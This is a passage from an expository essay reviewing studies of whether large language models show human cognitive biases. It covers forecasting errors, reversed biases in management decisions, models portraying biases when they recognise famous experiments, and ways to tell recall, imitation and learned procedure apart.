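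A model that had stopped imitating people would have no obvious reason to obey probability theory yet still make people's inconsistent choices on the preference questions. A model imitating a careful person would, since people who know statistics can still dislike losses. Reward training could also produce this pattern, because a program can check a probability but not an attitude to losses. Recall explains it less well, because the researchers used the original wording throughout and textbooks explain the inconsistency in the preference questions just as they explain the Linda problem, so recall should have helped with both. However, a model might recall what most people chose instead of what the textbook recommends.

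They also ran an experiment in which recall was impossible. They generated hundreds of random series, showed the models a graph of the first 40 values of each, and asked for forecasts. Each value depends on the one before:

x_t = μ + ρ x_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is random noise, μ is a constant that the researchers set to zero, and ρ is the share of the last value that carries over to the next. People tend to forecast as if ρ were larger than it is. Smaller models made the same error, but the next-value forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied roughly the correct ρ.

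But when the large models forecast five steps ahead, they made the human error too. If ρ is 0.4 and the last value is 50, the best forecast is 20 for the next step and 0.4⁵ × 50, or about 0.5, for the fifth. Someone who thinks ρ is 0.7 will forecast 8.4 for the fifth step instead. A model with a general procedure for such series could have applied the same rule five times. These models had at best a procedure for forecasting one step ahead, and their remaining errors tended to be in the same direction as people's.

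### When the bias runs backwards

A model can avoid a human bias and still be biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families on 30 management decisions, five for each of six biases. Each decision had a control version and a version with added or altered material that sways people, such as an irrelevant number. The models chose from a numbered scale of options, over 12,350 calls in total. The bias score works like the one Itzhak and colleagues used. It is positive when a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's, and a score of 1 means a shift across the whole scale.

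| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score | Direction in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Stay close to a number they have just seen | +0.163 | Human in all seven |
| Framing | Choose differently when gains become losses in the description | −0.336 | Reversed in all seven |
| Escalation of commitment | Continue a failing project they have invested in | −0.070 | Reversed in all seven |
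| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 | Reversed in all seven |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than gains | −0.586 | Reversed in all seven |
| Availability | Overestimate what comes easily to mind | −0.035 | Reversed in six |

When a bias is absent, the swaying material doesn't change the answer and the score is zero, whereas a reversed bias means the material shifts the answer in the opposite direction. The framing score corresponds to a shift of more than three options on an 11-option scale. The survey by Knipper and colleagues counted only answers in the human direction, so it would record a model with a reversed bias as unbiased.

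A reversed bias is harder to attribute to a careful human. Suppose that writer z has weight w_z and shifts by s_z in the human direction. The model's shift is then

Σ_z w_z s_z

Lay writers have a positive s_z, and perfectly careful writers have an s_z of zero. No set of weights makes the weighted sum negative, so selecting careful writers can remove a bias but not reverse it.

There are two ways around this. Some people suspect a trick and overcorrect, and a model could imitate them. The swaying material could also change the weight on each kind of writer, for instance by making the question look like a psychology test. But this second mechanism can't easily produce a large reversal. Suppose the material raises the careful writer's weight from 0.5 to 0.9 and moves lay writers up by two options. To get a shift of −3.36 options, lay writers would have to start 8.9 options above careful ones.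 An 11-option scale would then leave too little room for lay writers to move up two more.

Kraishan suggests that training may have pushed models past neutrality, or that the loss-aversion result comes from a norm of choosing whatever pays most on average. The second suggestion raises a problem with the score, because someone who cared only about average payoffs would choose the same way in two versions that offered the same bets. If that norm explains the negative score, the options must be worth different amounts in the two versions, and the models' shift may be correct.

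Five items per bias are also too few for firm conclusions. If each item were equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean the same way by chance once in 16 tries, on average. Only the results for framing and anchoring were statistically reliable across items. All seven models answered the same items, so their agreement doesn't show that they would react the same way to other questions about the same bias.

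Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce the biases. The size of Claude Haiku 4.5's biases barely changed when it went from no reasoning to an average of about 620 tokens of reasoning. By contrast, in the older reflection tests, telling GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra cut its tempting wrong answers from 80 to 29 percent. Algebra can solve a puzzle about doubling, and a developer can reward the correct answer, but a management decision may have no answer that can be calculated.

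### Human-like errors don't prove human-like reasoning

The opposite inference fails too, because a model can portray a bias. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on a measure of framing bias for which people score about 0.50. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model scored 0.02. When the prompt identified it as a framing experiment, the score rose to 0.62 for the textbook scenario and 0.79 for an invented one. The model can't have been repeating the textbook result, since the effect was larger in the invented scenario.

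Bose also tried Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people often go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never conformed in the routine version, but conformed 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Sometimes it stated the correct length and then followed the group. Recognising a famous test can therefore bring out a bias as well as hide one. But the named version had almost no effect on two Llama models unless the prompt also gave them an agreeable personality.

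In the anchoring tests, the number in the prompt had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers to general-knowledge questions, but the model more or less repeated the number when asked about invented goods. That may be sensible, because the prompt contained no other information about the answer. Some of the anchoring in the management decisions, the one human-like bias that Kraishan found, could have the same explanation.

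Models can even reproduce the effects of mental strain. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make choices after an easy or a demanding conversation with a chatbot. The demanding conversation strengthened some of their biases. Models that predicted these people's choices reproduced both the biases and the strengthening, without needing to be tired themselves. (The demanding conversation may have distracted the models as well.)

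Answers are better evidence of how a model reasons when the tester changes the step thought to cause the error. People go wrong on some price puzzles because the phrase "more than" prompts them to subtract. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed that phrase, GPT-3-davinci-003 got every such puzzle right. The phrase therefore seems to have misled both the model and people, although the model may have processed it differently. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, however, most wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Even GPT-3.5, which made human-like mistakes most often, made them in only 21.7 percent of cases.

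### What the answers can settle

A tester who sees only a finished model's answers can still rule out some explanations. If the model avoids a bias on new problems with unfamiliar content, it isn't just recalling famous answers. If its answers shift in the opposite direction from people's on enough different items, it isn't simply imitating a careful person. If it can predict which people will make an error and under what conditions, it still has the information needed to imitate them, even if its own answers don't contain the error.

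Bias-free answers can't easily show whether a model is imitating a careful writer or using a new procedure, since either could solve any number of new problems. To find out, the tester needs to compare the assistant with its base model. One way is to put new problems in a document that a careful writer seems to have written, let the base model continue it, and compare its error rate with the assistant's. If the rates are similar, imitating a careful writer is enough to explain the assistant's success. If the base model does much worse across many such documents, post-training has probably added some ability.

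Finding out whether a human shortcut is still at work behind a correct answer requires examining the model's internal activity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogBias* that one can't distinguish a stable internal bias from sensitivity to a prompt's wording from behaviour alone. In their study of belief bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues still found traces of the shortcut inside models whose answers had become mostly unbiased.

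None of these studies ran all four tests on the same bias in the same model. Different explanations may also be correct for different answers from one model. The model could recall the solution to the Linda problem, work out the bat puzzle by a procedure it learned from rewards, and answer a question about a bet as a cautious human adviser would.
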